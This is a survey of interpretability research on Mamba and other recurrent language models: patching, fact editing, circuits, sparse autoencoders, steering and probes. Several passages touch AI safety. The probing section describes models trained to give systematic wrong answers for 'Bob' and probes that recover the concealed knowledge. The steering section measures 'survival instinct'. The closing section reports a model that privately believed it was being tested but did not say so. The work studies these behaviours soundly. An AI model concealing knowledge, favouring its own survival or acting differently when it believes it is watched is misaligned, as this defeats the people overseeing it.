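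Sen Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, used patching to find where Mamba recalls facts. One of their prompts is "Michael Jordan professionally played", which the model should complete with "basketball". They ran the model three times:

- In the clean run, they gave the model this prompt and saved its internal values.
- In the corrupted run, they replaced Michael Jordan with Pelé, which changed the answer to "soccer".
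- In the patched run, they used the Pelé prompt again, but replaced the value at one layer and one token with the saved value from the clean run. The model then computed everything downstream as usual.

If the patched value carries the relevant information about Jordan, "basketball" becomes more likely again. The indirect effect is the share of the lost probability that comes back:

indirect effect = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

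For example, if the probability of "basketball" is 80% in the clean run, 5% in the corrupted run and 50% in the patched run, the indirect effect is 45/75, or 0.6.

Patching works on any network, but following one path is harder in a recurrent one. In a transformer, a researcher can block the link between two tokens by setting one attention weight to zero, leaving the other links in that layer alone. In Mamba, a change to the hidden state at one token carries over to every later token, and the decays set how fast it fades. Young (2026), in *WriteSAE*, multiplied such decays together to predict how an edit to the state changes later words' scores. The predictions were very accurate for Gated DeltaNet, a related recurrent design, but the formula failed on Mamba-2.

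Sen Sharma and colleagues tried to stop information flowing from one token to a single later token by subtracting the earlier token's term from the scan's sum. The model could often still use the token's information, because the convolution had already copied some of it into the next three positions, and those copies are hard to separate out. The team instead replaced the token's input to the convolution with an average value, which hides the token from all later tokens rather than just one.

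### Where Mamba recalls facts

The team studied a Mamba model with 2.8 billion parameters and 64 layers, and compared it with Pythia-2.8b, a transformer of similar size. They used patching on 400 facts of six types, such as countries' capitals and athletes' sports.

Patches had strong effects at the last token of the subject ("Jordan") in the early and middle layers, and at the last token of the prompt in the late layers. The effect at the end of the prompt is unsurprising, since restoring a late value there restores most of the computation. The effect at the subject suggests that the model retrieves facts about Jordan soon after processing the name. Transformers show the same pattern, but the shift from the subject to the end of the prompt was sharper in Mamba. At about layer 46, the effect at the subject's last token fell to almost zero and the effect at the end of the prompt jumped to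 1.

It was harder to tell which component recalls the fact. In Pythia, the feed-forward networks had a strong effect at the subject but not at the end of the prompt. Mamba's scan had a strong effect only at the end, much like a transformer's attention. But Mamba has no feed-forward networks, and none of its other components had a strong effect only at the subject. The gate came closest, but its effect was weak. In this respect, functions are less neatly divided among Mamba's components than among a transformer's.

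The researchers then tried to change facts using ROME (rank-one model editing), a method designed for transformers. ROME treats a weight matrix as a memory that turns one list of numbers (a key) into another (a value). Suppose a matrix turns the key (1, 0) into (3, 1), and a new fact requires (0, 2). ROME can subtract 3 from the top entry of the matrix's first column and add 1 to the bottom entry, and the key (0, 1) still gives the same result. Real keys overlap, so an edit can also affect other facts.

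They edited 2,000 facts, for example making Emmanuel Macron president of England, and scored each edit in three ways. Efficacy means the new answer becomes more likely than the old one. Generalisation means the same holds when the prompt is reworded. Specificity means similar subjects keep their own answers, so Joe Biden, for example, is still president of the United States. The overall score is a harmonic mean, which a single weak result lowers more than it would an ordinary average. Scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 have a harmonic mean of 0.54 and an ordinary average of 0.7.

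The paper plots the scores by layer and gives no single success rate. Edits to any of the three large matrices in a Mamba block scored highly across a range of early and middle layers, and edits to the output matrix worked best. Edits to the gate's matrix were much less successful at some middle layers. Scores for both the output and gate matrices dropped after about layer 43, which fits the patching results.

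These edits show that researchers can change a fact in Mamba, but they are weaker evidence of where the model stores it. An edit counts as successful if the new answer becomes more likely than the old one, even if it isn't the most likely answer, and edits to any of three matrices succeeded in many layers. Earlier work on transformers also found that the best places to edit are not always the places that patching identifies.

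The team also replaced each model's computation after the subject with a linear formula estimated from five examples. The formula gave the right answer for more than half the facts in 10 of 26 types of relation in Mamba and 11 of 26 in Pythia. Sen Sharma and colleagues conclude that the two architectures recall facts in similar ways. They suggest that the similarity comes from reading text in order, because a model can't recognise the whole subject until the end of its name. That is plausible, but they compared only one model of each type.

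### Cutting single links after all

In *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow*, Endy, Grosbard and colleagues (2025) went back to cutting single links. They set the hidden attention weight between two tokens to zero in nine neighbouring layers at a time, and tested 672 facts that all their models had recalled correctly. This doesn't remove the copies that Mamba's convolution makes in neighbouring positions. Still, cutting the links from the subject to the final token in the later middle layers made the right answer less likely in the original Mamba (Mamba-1), Mamba-2 and the transformer GPT-2.

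GPT-2's final token relied on the words that state the relation, such as "professionally played", in the earliest layers, while Mamba's relied on them in later layers. Sen Sharma and colleagues had found that these words mattered in Mamba's early middle layers. Both results could be right, because Sen Sharma and colleagues hid the words from every later token, while Endy and colleagues cut only the direct links to the final token.

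Cutting links in Mamba may give misleading results. When researchers blocked the final token's contribution to itself in the last nine layers of Mamba-1, the probability of the right answer rose to nearly 1, whatever it had been before. They can't yet explain this. The cut may put the model into a state it never reaches in normal use, so the effect may tell us little about how the model normally works.

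They also sorted Mamba's channels by how quickly their memory fades. Cutting only the slowest-fading third of the channels between the subject and the final token had much the same effect as cutting all of them, while cutting the fastest-fading third had little or no effect. Researchers can therefore use the speed they read from each channel to identify which ones are likely to carry a fact across a sentence.

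### How a small Mamba keeps track of names

Ensign and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba*, looked for a circuit that performs a task researchers often use to study transformers. The model must complete sentences such as "Then Anna, Tom and Maria went to the shop. Maria and Anna gave a book to", where the right answer is Tom, the only name that appears once. They chose a Mamba model with 370 million parameters and 48 layers because it was the smallest that did the task well, with about 96% accuracy.

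The researchers first used ablations, which remove a component's contribution or replace it with something misleading. In one experiment, they replaced a layer's input at one token with the input from a prompt containing a different name. In another, they set a layer's whole output to zero. Both experiments suggested that layers 0 and 39 (counting from 0) were important. The researchers could remove about half of the other layers with little loss of accuracy.

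A third experiment tested which layers need to move information between tokens. The researchers blocked this movement in every layer, then restored it one layer at a time, always choosing the layer that helped most, until accuracy reached about 90%. They repeated this for different prompt templates and name changes. Layers 39 and 15 were in every final set of restored layers, but layer 0 was missing from 82% of them. So layer 0 seems mainly to process each name in place, while layer 39 is a bottleneck for information about the names.

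Layer 39 takes in each name one token late. In "Anna, Tom and Maria", the information about Tom enters the layer's hidden state at "and". Either an earlier layer or layer 39's own convolution could have moved it there. To find out which, Ensign and Garriga-Alonso separately patched the convolution's inputs from the current token and each of the two before it. The information came from the previous token, so layer 39's convolution moves it. The researchers don't know why the model learned this shift.

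The researchers then used this finding to control the model's answer. For each name, they averaged the scan's input at the following token over 50 to 100 prompts. In a new prompt, they subtracted the average for the original name and added the average for another. The model's preferred answer changed to the intended name more than 95% of the time. This meets much of the standard for inspectability, because they could say where and in what form the layer receives a name, and correctly predict the effect of changing it.

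The averages for the first three names worked in each other's positions, but were much less compatible with the fourth and fifth, which repeat earlier names. The model therefore probably distinguishes new names from repeated ones, the main step in solving the task, before layer 39. The study doesn't explain how the earlier layers do this, or how later layers turn layer 39's output into a word. An automated search found a sparse network of connections that was 88% accurate on new prompts, but this kind of search doesn't show what each connection does.

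### Similar scores, different mechanisms

The convolution is also important when Mamba looks up pairs. Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models*, trained small models of several types on associative recall, where a model sees pairs of keys and values, then one of the keys again, and has to give its value. After "A 2 C 3 F 9 C", for example, the answer is 3. In the main experiment, each text had 32 pairs.

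A transformer usually solves this with induction. One layer stores information about the key C at the position of its value, 3. When C appears again, a later layer finds that position and copies the 3. The researchers tested for this by replacing the key with an incorrect one, so the model gives the wrong answer, and then restoring the second layer's original input at a single position. If restoring it at the value's position brings back the right answer, the first layer must have stored the key there. If restoring it at the final, repeated key works instead, the first layer must already have retrieved the answer.

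The table shows the average probability of the right answer for the widest models tested. The Based architecture alternates short convolutions with linear attention, and DeltaNet and Hyena are other alternatives to the transformer.

| Model | Normal | Wrong key | Restored at the value | Restored at the repeated key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 100% | 4.8% | 100% | 4.3% |
| Based | 98.5% | 7.4% | 98.5% | 7.1% |
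| Mamba | 90.3% | 4.9% | 5.4% | 90.3% |
| DeltaNet | 84.8% | 1.3% | 0.5% | 84.7% |
| Hyena | 29.9% | 1.5% | 1.6% | 29.9% |

The transformer and the Based model use induction across two layers, while Mamba reaches the answer after one layer. We therefore can't tell which mechanism a model has learned from a score of 90% or more on this task.

The mechanism inside Mamba's first layer makes the difference seem smaller. The short convolution usually moves information about a key to the next key, so in "C 3 F" the position of F holds information about both C and 3. The scan then retrieves the 3 when C appears again. Arora and colleagues count this as induction too, because the model still links the pair before retrieving the value. Nine of the ten Mamba models that learned the task to any useful degree worked this way.

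Mamba's convolution normally covers four tokens. The model still learned the task when the convolution covered two, but failed almost completely when it covered one or was removed. A convolution that covers only the current token can't combine a key with its value. The Based model also failed when the researchers replaced its short convolutions with long ones.

They then changed the task so that a key and its value could be any distance apart, as related words often are in a sentence. Mamba did best on this version. Even without its convolution it scored 93.4%, ahead of Based at 92.2%, and it had switched to storing the key at the value's position, like a transformer. So the mechanism depends on the task and on small design choices, as well as on whether a model is recurrent. These were small models trained on artificial data, and larger language models may combine several mechanisms. Like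 Based, Liquid AI's LFM2 combines short convolutions with attention, so it might divide the work between them in the same way, but the study didn't include it.

### The state sink

Many transformers direct much of their attention to the first token of a text, whatever that token is. Researchers call this an attention sink. In *A Circuit, Not The Circuit*, Jiang and Zhang (June 2026) examined a counterpart in Mamba, the state sink. Mamba's step size, which controls how strongly a token overwrites the memory, is unusually large at boundaries such as newlines and the marker that opens a text. Each channel in Mamba-1 has its own step size, while Mamba-2 groups channels into heads and uses one step size per head.

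The researchers wanted to know whether the heads that respond most clearly to a boundary are the ones the model relies on there. In a Mamba-2 model with 2.7 billion parameters and 5,120 heads, they measured each head's response to four types of token, including newlines and the opening marker. They found 254 specialists (set A), whose step size rose well above its usual level for the opening marker but for none of the other types. They also selected the 254 heads with the highest activation (set B). The two sets shared only 13 heads, about as many as two random sets of this size would.

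They then suppressed each set's output and measured the rise in the model's loss, in nats. A rise of one nat means the probability of the right token falls, on geometric average, to about 37% of what it was. The table shows how much more the loss rose than when they suppressed random sets of the same size. It covers the first eight tokens of a text and the prediction of newlines.

| Heads suppressed | First eight tokens | Newlines |
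|---|---|---|
| Set A | 1.70 | 6.79 |
| Set B | 2.40 | 7.34 |
| Set A without the 13 shared heads | 0.82 | 6.58 |
| Set B without the 13 shared heads | −0.16 | 1.68 |

Either set could be taken for the circuit under the usual test, which is a large effect compared with random heads. A researcher who had found only one set would reasonably have concluded that its heads handle the boundary.

The last two rows complicate this result. For the first eight tokens, set B without the 13 shared heads did no more damage than random heads, so its effect depends on them. In a smaller, 1.3-billion-parameter model, the same was true of set A for both measurements. Both sets had an effect without the shared heads only for newlines in the larger model. Jiang and Zhang do not conclude that there are always two separate circuits. But at least one set still had an effect without the shared heads in every case,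 so the shared heads are not the whole circuit either.

Suppressing heads also can't distinguish two alternative circuits from two parts of a larger one, because removing either part can break the larger circuit even if neither part could do the task alone. But if set A and set B were complete alternatives, and the model could switch freely between them, removing one should do little harm. The large effects therefore suggest that the work is spread over many heads, and that each method found some of them.

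Two other results show how little a head's response can reveal about its role. Jiang and Zhang identified "dual" heads, which responded strongly to exactly two types of token and made up 35% of the heads in the larger model. Their responses to newlines and to the opening marker had a cosine similarity of about 0.9 (where 1 means identical in direction), but randomly chosen heads reached 0.82 to 0.86. Suppressing the dual heads also had different effects from suppressing the specialists, and on one set of texts it harmed newline prediction less than suppressing random heads did.

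The researchers chose the specialist heads because their step size, Mamba's counterpart to the liquid neuron's time constant, rose at a boundary. In Mamba-2, removing that rise changed the loss by at most 0.16 nats, while suppressing the heads' output changed it by 1.5 to 7.3 nats. The rise was a good sign that a head mattered, but it wasn't the main reason why. In Mamba-1, changing the step size had a much larger effect on the first eight tokens, but that intervention was also stronger because it removed a fixed part of the step size as well.

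The specialist heads matter for retrieval as well as for boundaries. Jiang and Zhang tested whether the larger Mamba-2 model could retrieve information hidden in a text of 1,024 tokens. It succeeded in all 30 trials normally and in none with the specialists suppressed. Suppressing the same number of other heads with large step-size activations did not stop it from doing the task. In Mamba-1, however, suppressing a similar control set also reduced success to zero, so more than one set of components was essential in that model.

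Jiang and Zhang suggest that sharing a step size within a head forces the head to handle several types of boundary, which spreads the work across overlapping sets of heads. In support, they found few dual heads in four Pythia transformers, and suppressing those heads had almost no effect. But Mamba-2 differs from the other models in several ways, so the cause isn't certain. The results also depend on how the state sink is identified. The state sinks found by four other methods overlapped with the specialists by only 7% to 15%, far below the 40% the researchers had predicted.

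### Whether transformers have the same problem

Transformers can also have several circuits for one task. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, studied GPT-2 on the same kind of name task that Ensign and Garriga-Alonso used for Mamba. They searched for a small set of connections that could do the task with every other connection set to zero, then searched again with a penalty for reusing connections from the first set. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared 96. Each did the task with 100% accuracy.

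Chen and colleagues showed that either of two sets is enough, which is different evidence from Jiang and Zhang's state-sink result that removing either of two sets does harm. Researchers already knew that GPT-2 has backup heads, which take over the name task if someone disables the main ones. Chen and colleagues argue that their circuits are not backups, because the circuits coexist in the normal model. As they searched for 20 circuits, the set of connections common to all those found kept shrinking. They also found a circuit with only three connections, and could still find good circuits after ruling out any one of the three.

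Their results also raise a doubt about what such circuits explain, because a circuit that works in isolation may not work the same way inside the full model. When they removed either of the first two circuits and kept everything else, accuracy fell to about 46%, even though more than 90% of the other circuit remained and that circuit had been perfect by itself. The missing connections may have been essential, or the rest of the model may have interfered. A search can also assemble a mechanism that the model doesn't normally use, as Drori's did when it found a circuit for a nonsense rule about names in a sparse transformer.

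The problem also occurs outside language models. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks on logical functions, keeping them small enough to check every candidate explanation. They found that several circuits could reproduce the same behaviour, and that one circuit could have several interpretations. These networks had neither attention nor recurrence, so the problem seems to come partly from the tests researchers use to accept an explanation.

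Researchers who claim to have found the mechanism behind a behaviour should therefore look for a second one. Jiang and Zhang recommend finding another set of components by a different method, then suppressing the parts that the two sets don't share, which took only two extra runs in their study. Claims about a single necessary step are easier to defend than claims about a whole circuit. The search that restored Mamba's layers one by one always chose layer 39 first, so it could have missed a combination that works without that layer. But setting layer 39's output to zero also disrupted the task, and changing the names the layer received changed the answer. Those results would still stand if someone found a second circuit elsewhere.

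## Features, probes and steering in recurrent language models

Activation patching can show that part of a model carries certain information, but researchers have to know what to look for. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso could swap the names in Mamba's layer 39 because they had chosen a task about names. To find out what else a model represents, researchers often train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that expresses the model's internal activity as a few active features.

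### Training a sparse autoencoder

An SAE usually works on the running total at one layer and one token, a list of numbers called x. In the standard form, which Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, set out, the SAE has two steps:

z = σ(x·W_enc + b_enc)

x̂ = z·W_dec + b_dec

The first step, the encoder, computes how active each feature is. The function σ sets low values to zero, so most features are off. The second step, the decoder, rebuilds the original activity as x̂. Each feature has a fixed direction, stored as a row of W_dec, and x̂ is the sum of these directions weighted by the features' activity (plus a constant). Training adjusts the weights to minimise

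loss = |x − x̂|² + λ × (number of active features)

The first term is the reconstruction error, and λ sets the penalty for each active feature. Many SAEs penalise the sum of the features' activations instead of the number of active features, because the sum changes smoothly.

Superposition, in which a network stores more concepts than it has neurons, is the main reason for using SAEs. In the earlier example, two neurons represented the concepts A, B and C with the patterns (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). An SAE with three features could use these patterns as both its encoder and decoder weights. If the neurons' activity is (−0.5, 0.87), the encoder's weighted sums are −0.5 for A, 1 for B and −0.5 for C. Setting the negative values to zero leaves only B, and the decoder rebuilds the activity exactly. If A and B occur together, the SAE identifies both but underestimates their strength.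 Both features come out at 0.5, and the rebuilt activity is half the size of the original.

### How researchers judge a feature

The features of a trained SAE are numbered but have no names. To name a feature, a person or a language model usually reads the passages in which it is most active and writes a short description. Jørgensen and Hansen instead used tags, such as "baseball", that users had added to posts on the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. They matched a feature to a tag if the feature was active in most posts with that tag and in few others.

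A feature can be active at the right times and still have no effect on the model's output. Researchers test for an effect by steering, which means shifting the model's internal activity in a chosen direction to change its behaviour. Jørgensen and Hansen set one feature to a fixed high value, decoded the result, and added back whatever the SAE had failed to reconstruct, so that the rest of the activity stayed the same. A language model then rated the steered text for fluency, for following the user's instruction and for including the concept. On Gemma 2, a transformer with nine billion parameters, the best-matched features steered almost as well as LoRA, a form of further training that uses relatively little compute. Asking for the concept in the prompt still worked better.

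A convincing description may also reveal little about what a model has learned. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that SAEs and several other methods can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. The title refers to a brain scan in which standard statistics seemed to show a dead salmon's brain responding to human emotions. Training an SAE on an untrained copy of the same model is therefore a useful control.

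### Why a recurrent state is different

Like transformers, Mamba and other recurrent language models have a residual stream at each token, a running total that the layers add to, so a sparse autoencoder (SAE) can work on it without changes. But later tokens get most of their information about earlier ones from the hidden state, and the residual stream at one token doesn't fully describe that state.

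A recurrent model's state combines contributions from many tokens, so a feature found there could come from any of them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, lists as open questions how recurrent states store information, whether they use superposition, and how to trace causes through their updates.

The first tests on recurrent language models mostly used the running total, where researchers could borrow methods designed for transformers.

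### Steering Mamba and RWKV

Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024), in *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, tested three such methods on Mamba and on RWKV, another family of recurrent language models. For steering, they compared a 2.8-billion-parameter Mamba model with BTLM-3B, a transformer of similar size trained on the same text, and a 7-billion-parameter RWKV model with Llama 2 7B.

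The researchers found a direction without using an SAE. They took multiple-choice questions about a behaviour, such as whether the model would agree to a change in how it works, and gave the model each question with each of its two answers. They then subtracted the model's average activity for one kind of answer from its average for the other. The difference is a steering vector, which they multiplied by a number between −3 and 3 and added to the running total while the model answered new questions.

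Steering changed the probability of a behaviour by at most 0.15 in Mamba (for survival instinct) and 0.20 in BTLM (for making up facts). Steering had little or no effect on several behaviours, including flattery and refusal. RWKV responded less than Llama 2 on some behaviours, but more predictably, since a larger multiplier tended to keep moving it in the same direction. These figures are somewhat optimistic for all four models because the researchers reported the layer with the largest effect at each multiplier, and a user who had to choose one layer in advance would probably see smaller effects.

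Paulo and colleagues expected a recurrent model to be easier to steer because it compresses the past into one state. They calculated a second vector from this state in the same way and added it to the state. This also changed the models' behaviour, but using both vectors worked only slightly better than steering the running total alone, and their combined effect was smaller than the sum of their separate effects. Changing the running total probably also changes what goes into the state, so the second edit partly repeats the first.

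Steering through the state is more convenient than steering through the running total, where the researchers have to add the vector at every token to steer a whole reply. With the state, they added it once, just before the reply, and the model carried it forward. A vector for writing in French made RWKV tell a story about dogs in French. This and the other stories in the paper are examples, so they don't show how often the technique works.

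### Reading predictions early

The second method reads a model's prediction before the model has finished computing it. The model normally turns the final running total into a score for every possible next token. The logit lens applies this last step to an earlier total, skipping the remaining layers. The tuned lens first adjusts the earlier total with a linear formula, which researchers train separately for each layer to match the model's final prediction.

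The tuned lens worked on three sizes of Mamba and on a three-billion-parameter RWKV model. As in transformers, it predicted text better than the logit lens at every layer, and its predictions improved steadily with depth. At the same relative depth, Mamba's predictions were worse than those of RWKV and the transformer Pythia. Paulo and colleagues suggest that this is because Mamba uses the same table to encode input tokens and to score output tokens. In the earliest layers, the lens therefore tends to return the token the model has just read. If they are right, the difference comes from a design choice that a transformer could share, not from recurrence.

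### Probing for knowledge the model conceals

The third method is meant to recover knowledge that is missing from a model's answers. The researchers trained versions of Mamba and BTLM on 11 tasks, including arithmetic, judging sentiment and answering science questions. They trained the models to answer correctly when the prompt contained "Alice" and to make systematic errors when it contained "Bob". The researchers then trained probes, which are simple formulas, to predict the correct answer from the running total.

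The probes learned only from easy questions with "Alice" in the prompt, and the researchers tested them on hard questions with "Bob". The score is the chance that a probe ranks a random true answer above a random false one, so guessing gives 0.5. Across six types of probe, the average was 0.71 to 0.78 for Mamba and 0.66 to 0.75 for the transformer, and Mamba was ahead with every type. (The paper's main table gives the transformer 0.52 for one type, but the scores for individual tasks average 0.71.)

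The scores behind these averages varied widely by task. Probes on Mamba averaged 0.92 for sentiment but 0.50 for two of the arithmetic tasks. On one of these, modular arithmetic, Mamba itself scored only 0.59 on hard questions when the prompt said "Alice", so the probes had little knowledge to find. On the other, which involved squares, it scored 0.77, so the probes missed information that the model could use.

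The researchers also tried to detect when the model was in its "Bob" mode by checking whether the probes' outputs across all layers looked unusual. Detection scores were slightly lower on Mamba (0.76 to 0.82) than on the transformer (0.81 to 0.85), so neither architecture was consistently easier to read. All the probes used the running total, so the hidden state may hold knowledge that they missed.

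### Matching features between Mamba and Pythia

If a probe works on two models, both contain the information it was trained to find, but they may represent everything else differently. *Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2024) used SAEs to compare Mamba-130M and Pythia-160M more broadly. The two models were trained on the same text and use the same tokenizer. Mamba has 24 layers and Pythia has 12, but both have a residual stream of 768 dimensions.

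The team trained one SAE with 24,576 features for each layer of each model. They then ran a million tokens of web text through both models and recorded when each feature was active. For each Pythia feature, they looked for the Mamba feature whose activity correlated most closely with it.

A correlation is hard to interpret on its own because even two SAEs trained on the same model find somewhat different features. The researchers therefore repeated the search with two controls and also tried matching single neurons.

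| What they matched with Pythia | Average best correlation |
|---|---|
| New SAEs trained on the same Pythia model | 0.81 |
| SAEs on a Pythia model trained from a different random start | 0.76 |
| SAEs on Mamba | 0.74 |
| Single neurons in Pythia and Mamba, without SAEs | close to 0 |

Replacing Pythia with Mamba lowered the average by only 0.02 more than retraining Pythia did. More than 30% of Pythia's features had a Mamba match with a correlation above 0.95. Matching features tended to lie at the same relative depth, so a feature in Pythia's sixth layer usually had its match around Mamba's twelfth. The experiment gave similar results with RWKV.

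The search was slightly biased in Mamba's favour because Mamba has twice as many layers, and therefore twice as many SAE features, which makes a high correlation more likely by chance. Many of the closest matches were also simple features that respond to a single token, such as a punctuation mark or a word ending. Two models that read the same tokens have to distinguish them, and even an untrained model's running total contains information about the current token. More complex features usually had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8. Wang and colleagues partly correct for this by comparing each feature's match in Mamba with its match in the retrained Pythia. The difference was close to zero for more than 60% of features. A comparison with an untrained Mamba would show how much of the remaining similarity comes from learning.

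Wang and colleagues also studied how Mamba continues a repeated phrase. If a text contains "Mary Smith said" and later "Mary", the model should predict "Smith" next. This is induction, the mechanism that Arora and colleagues studied in small models trained on artificial data. Wang's team used path patching on the trained language model and found that the state in layer 17 mattered most, with a weaker effect in layer 20.

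A transformer links the two words at "Smith", but Mamba's short convolution combines them one token later, at "said". The same delay occurs in most of Arora and colleagues' Mamba models and in Ensign and Garriga-Alonso's name task. Wang and colleagues call the two mechanisms the same algorithm, which is fair for the overall steps, but they didn't measure how similar the circuits are.

### WriteSAE: features for the state

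The Mamba and Pythia comparison took its features from the running total, so they don't describe what Mamba stores in memory. Young designed WriteSAE to find features in the recurrent state and test them by replacing what the model writes there.

The main experiments used Gated DeltaNet layers in Qwen3.5-0.8B, a hybrid model with 0.8 billion parameters. The state in these layers is a table. Each token computes a key and a value, multiplies every entry of the key by every entry of the value, and adds the products to the table. With a key of (1, 2) and a value of (3, 1), the token adds

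| | 3 | 1 |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | 3 | 1 |
| **2** | 6 | 2 |

If the table was empty, a later token that reads it with the query (1, 0) gets back (3, 1). The layer also weakens the table's old contents and partly erases what it had stored under similar keys.

An ordinary SAE would treat the table as one long list and could learn features with any pattern of entries. Such a feature may combine several writes and may not have the form of a single write. Young required each feature to be the product of two short lists, like a real write, which also reduces its size from 16,384 numbers to 256.

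For the test, Young ran the model on a text until a feature became active, then replaced the model's write at that token with the feature. He measured how much this changed the model's prediction, and compared that with the change from deleting the write or inserting a random one. The table shows the median change, where lower is better, and how often inserting the feature changed the prediction less than deleting the write.

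| Model and layer | Feature | Deletion | Random write | Feature better than deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, layer 1 | 2.07 | 2.82 | 3.58 | 93.9% |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, layer 9 | 0.40 | 1.09 | 2.02 | 91.2% |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, layer 17 | 1.82 | 2.58 | 3.43 | 92.3% |
| Mamba-2-370M, layer 24 | 0.97 | 1.62 | 2.32 | 88.1% |

Across the three Qwen layers, features did better than deletion at 92.4% of 4,851 positions. This is good evidence that they capture something the model uses, but deletion is an easy standard to beat. In layer 1, the median change was only about a quarter smaller with the feature than with deletion, so most of the write's effect was still missing.

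The features' special shape also mattered less than one might expect. Young trained an ordinary SAE on the same Qwen layer and extracted the strongest write-shaped part of each feature. Both this method and WriteSAE beat deletion about 91% of the time. On Mamba-2, where he adapted WriteSAE to a different kind of write, it scored 83%, compared with 76% for the ordinary SAE. On RWKV-7, both were close to chance.

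### Steering through the state

Young's formula for predicting the effect of an edit also gives a direction to write into the model's state to elicit a particular word. He wrote this direction into the Qwen model's state at three consecutive tokens, at three times the strength of a normal write. For words the model had initially ranked between 100th and 1,000th, the share that appeared in the next 20 tokens rose from 33.3% to 100%.

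That result covers 300 of the 1,200 trials. Across all the trials, which included common words, rare words and words unrelated to the context, the share rose from 8.3% to 25%. Since 25% of 1,200 is 300, every success came from the one favourable group. The formula was also less accurate for choosing edits than for explaining existing features. With a single edit, it correctly predicted whether a word would become more or less likely in 84.6% of trials, but the predicted size of the change correlated only weakly with the measured size (0.16). In 3,600 trials on Mamba-2, the edits had no effect on which words appeared.

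In a separate experiment on a four-billion-parameter Qwen model, Young strengthened features that were most active at the ends of sentences. The number of line breaks in 400 tokens fell from 16.8 to 11.2. Strengthening random features raised the number to 19.0, so the reduction wasn't just a side effect of disturbing the state. A similar attempt to produce more capitalised words failed, apparently because no feature in that part of the model separated names from other words.

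Two problems limit what WriteSAE can explain so far. When Young retrained it from a different random start, fewer than 1% of the features pointed in nearly the same direction as before, so a researcher who labels a feature can't expect to find it in the next run. The replacement test also failed in the part of the four-billion-parameter model where Young tried it. Replacing a write with a feature worked better than deleting the write in only 48% of cases. The SAE had reconstructed this model's state more accurately than the smaller model's, so a low reconstruction error doesn't guarantee that features can replace real writes.

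### Bottlenecks in Mamba's activity

In *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*, Sunku Mohan, Gupta and colleagues (2026) used interpretability methods to look for weaknesses in Mamba and fix them. They describe a bottleneck as a place where a few parts of the model have to carry most of the information. They measured how widely each layer of Mamba-130M spreads its computation over its parameters, and took a sharp spike at layer 20 as the sign of a bottleneck.

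They then looked for the parts of the layer's activity that varied most with Mamba's step size. They set these parts to zero to see which mattered for predicting text, and kept 668 of 768. To steer the model, they multiplied the most important of these by 5 and the others by 2. They chose these factors using a general collection of text and didn't adjust them for each test.

Steering improved performance by an average of 8.27% across seven models and six benchmarks. The researchers also built a modified model, Stable-Mamba, and trained it from scratch. The table gives three of their results.

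| Test | Mamba | Steered Mamba | Stable-Mamba |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a fact hidden in a long text | 84.0% | 92.0% | 90.0% |
| Answering questions | 66.7% | 76.0% | 82.0% |
| Pathfinder, a test with long inputs | 60.0% | 74.0% | 95.0% |

The gains suggest that the layer's normal activity was too weak for these tests. They are weaker evidence of a narrow bottleneck, because the researchers amplified 668 of the layer's 768 parts (87%). Any other choice of 668 would include at least 568 of the same parts. Amplifying all 768, or a random 668, would show whether the selection mattered.

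Stable-Mamba has only 256 more parameters than Mamba, but it combines seven changes, including memories that work at several speeds, new gates, and a sparse form of attention that adds information from the whole text. Sunku Mohan and colleagues didn't test each change separately, so the improvement can't confirm their diagnosis of layer 20. Attention alone might account for much of the improvement. Training versions with one change removed at a time would show which changes helped.

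They also compared how Mamba and a small transformer, GPT-2, store facts. Disrupting the parts of Mamba that respond to its step size made it worse at predicting all nine types of fact they tested, while disrupting parts of GPT-2 made it worse at only two. The paper quotes a 394% rise in Mamba's perplexity, but that figure is for one type of fact, and the average rise in its table is about 198%. GPT-2 has no step size, so it isn't clear that they disrupted equally important parts of the two models.

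### How far transformer research has got

Research on transformers covers much larger models but hasn't fully explained any of them. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced circuits in Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering towards practical problems.

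Anthropic's team reported a similar change a year later. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the team had aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable components. Over the previous year, it had focused more on research likely to help with AI safety immediately or within six to 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so reading their output reveals less.

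Some newer methods produce explanations that people can read, but with less detail than a circuit. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to describe another's internal activity in words, and a second to rebuild the activity from the description. When they applied this to Claude Opus 4.6, they found cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe an improved lens that reads out the intermediate concepts a model uses in its reasoning. This is a more ambitious goal than reading out early predictions, as Paulo and colleagues did with Mamba.

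Other researchers are again studying single neurons, which many had stopped doing because the neurons seemed polysemantic. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for much of this confusion. From preliminary checks of the transformer Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of neurons have one main function in each direction of their activity. He calls this a working hypothesis, and the percentage depends on what counts as one function.

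*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) gives more detailed evidence from the feed-forward neurons of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a 35-billion-parameter model. Setting the weakest 92.2% of neuron activity to zero raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. Using short written descriptions of the neurons, a second model distinguished passages that activate a neuron from random ones with 95% accuracy. These descriptions work best for strong activity, which also produces most of the neurons' effect.

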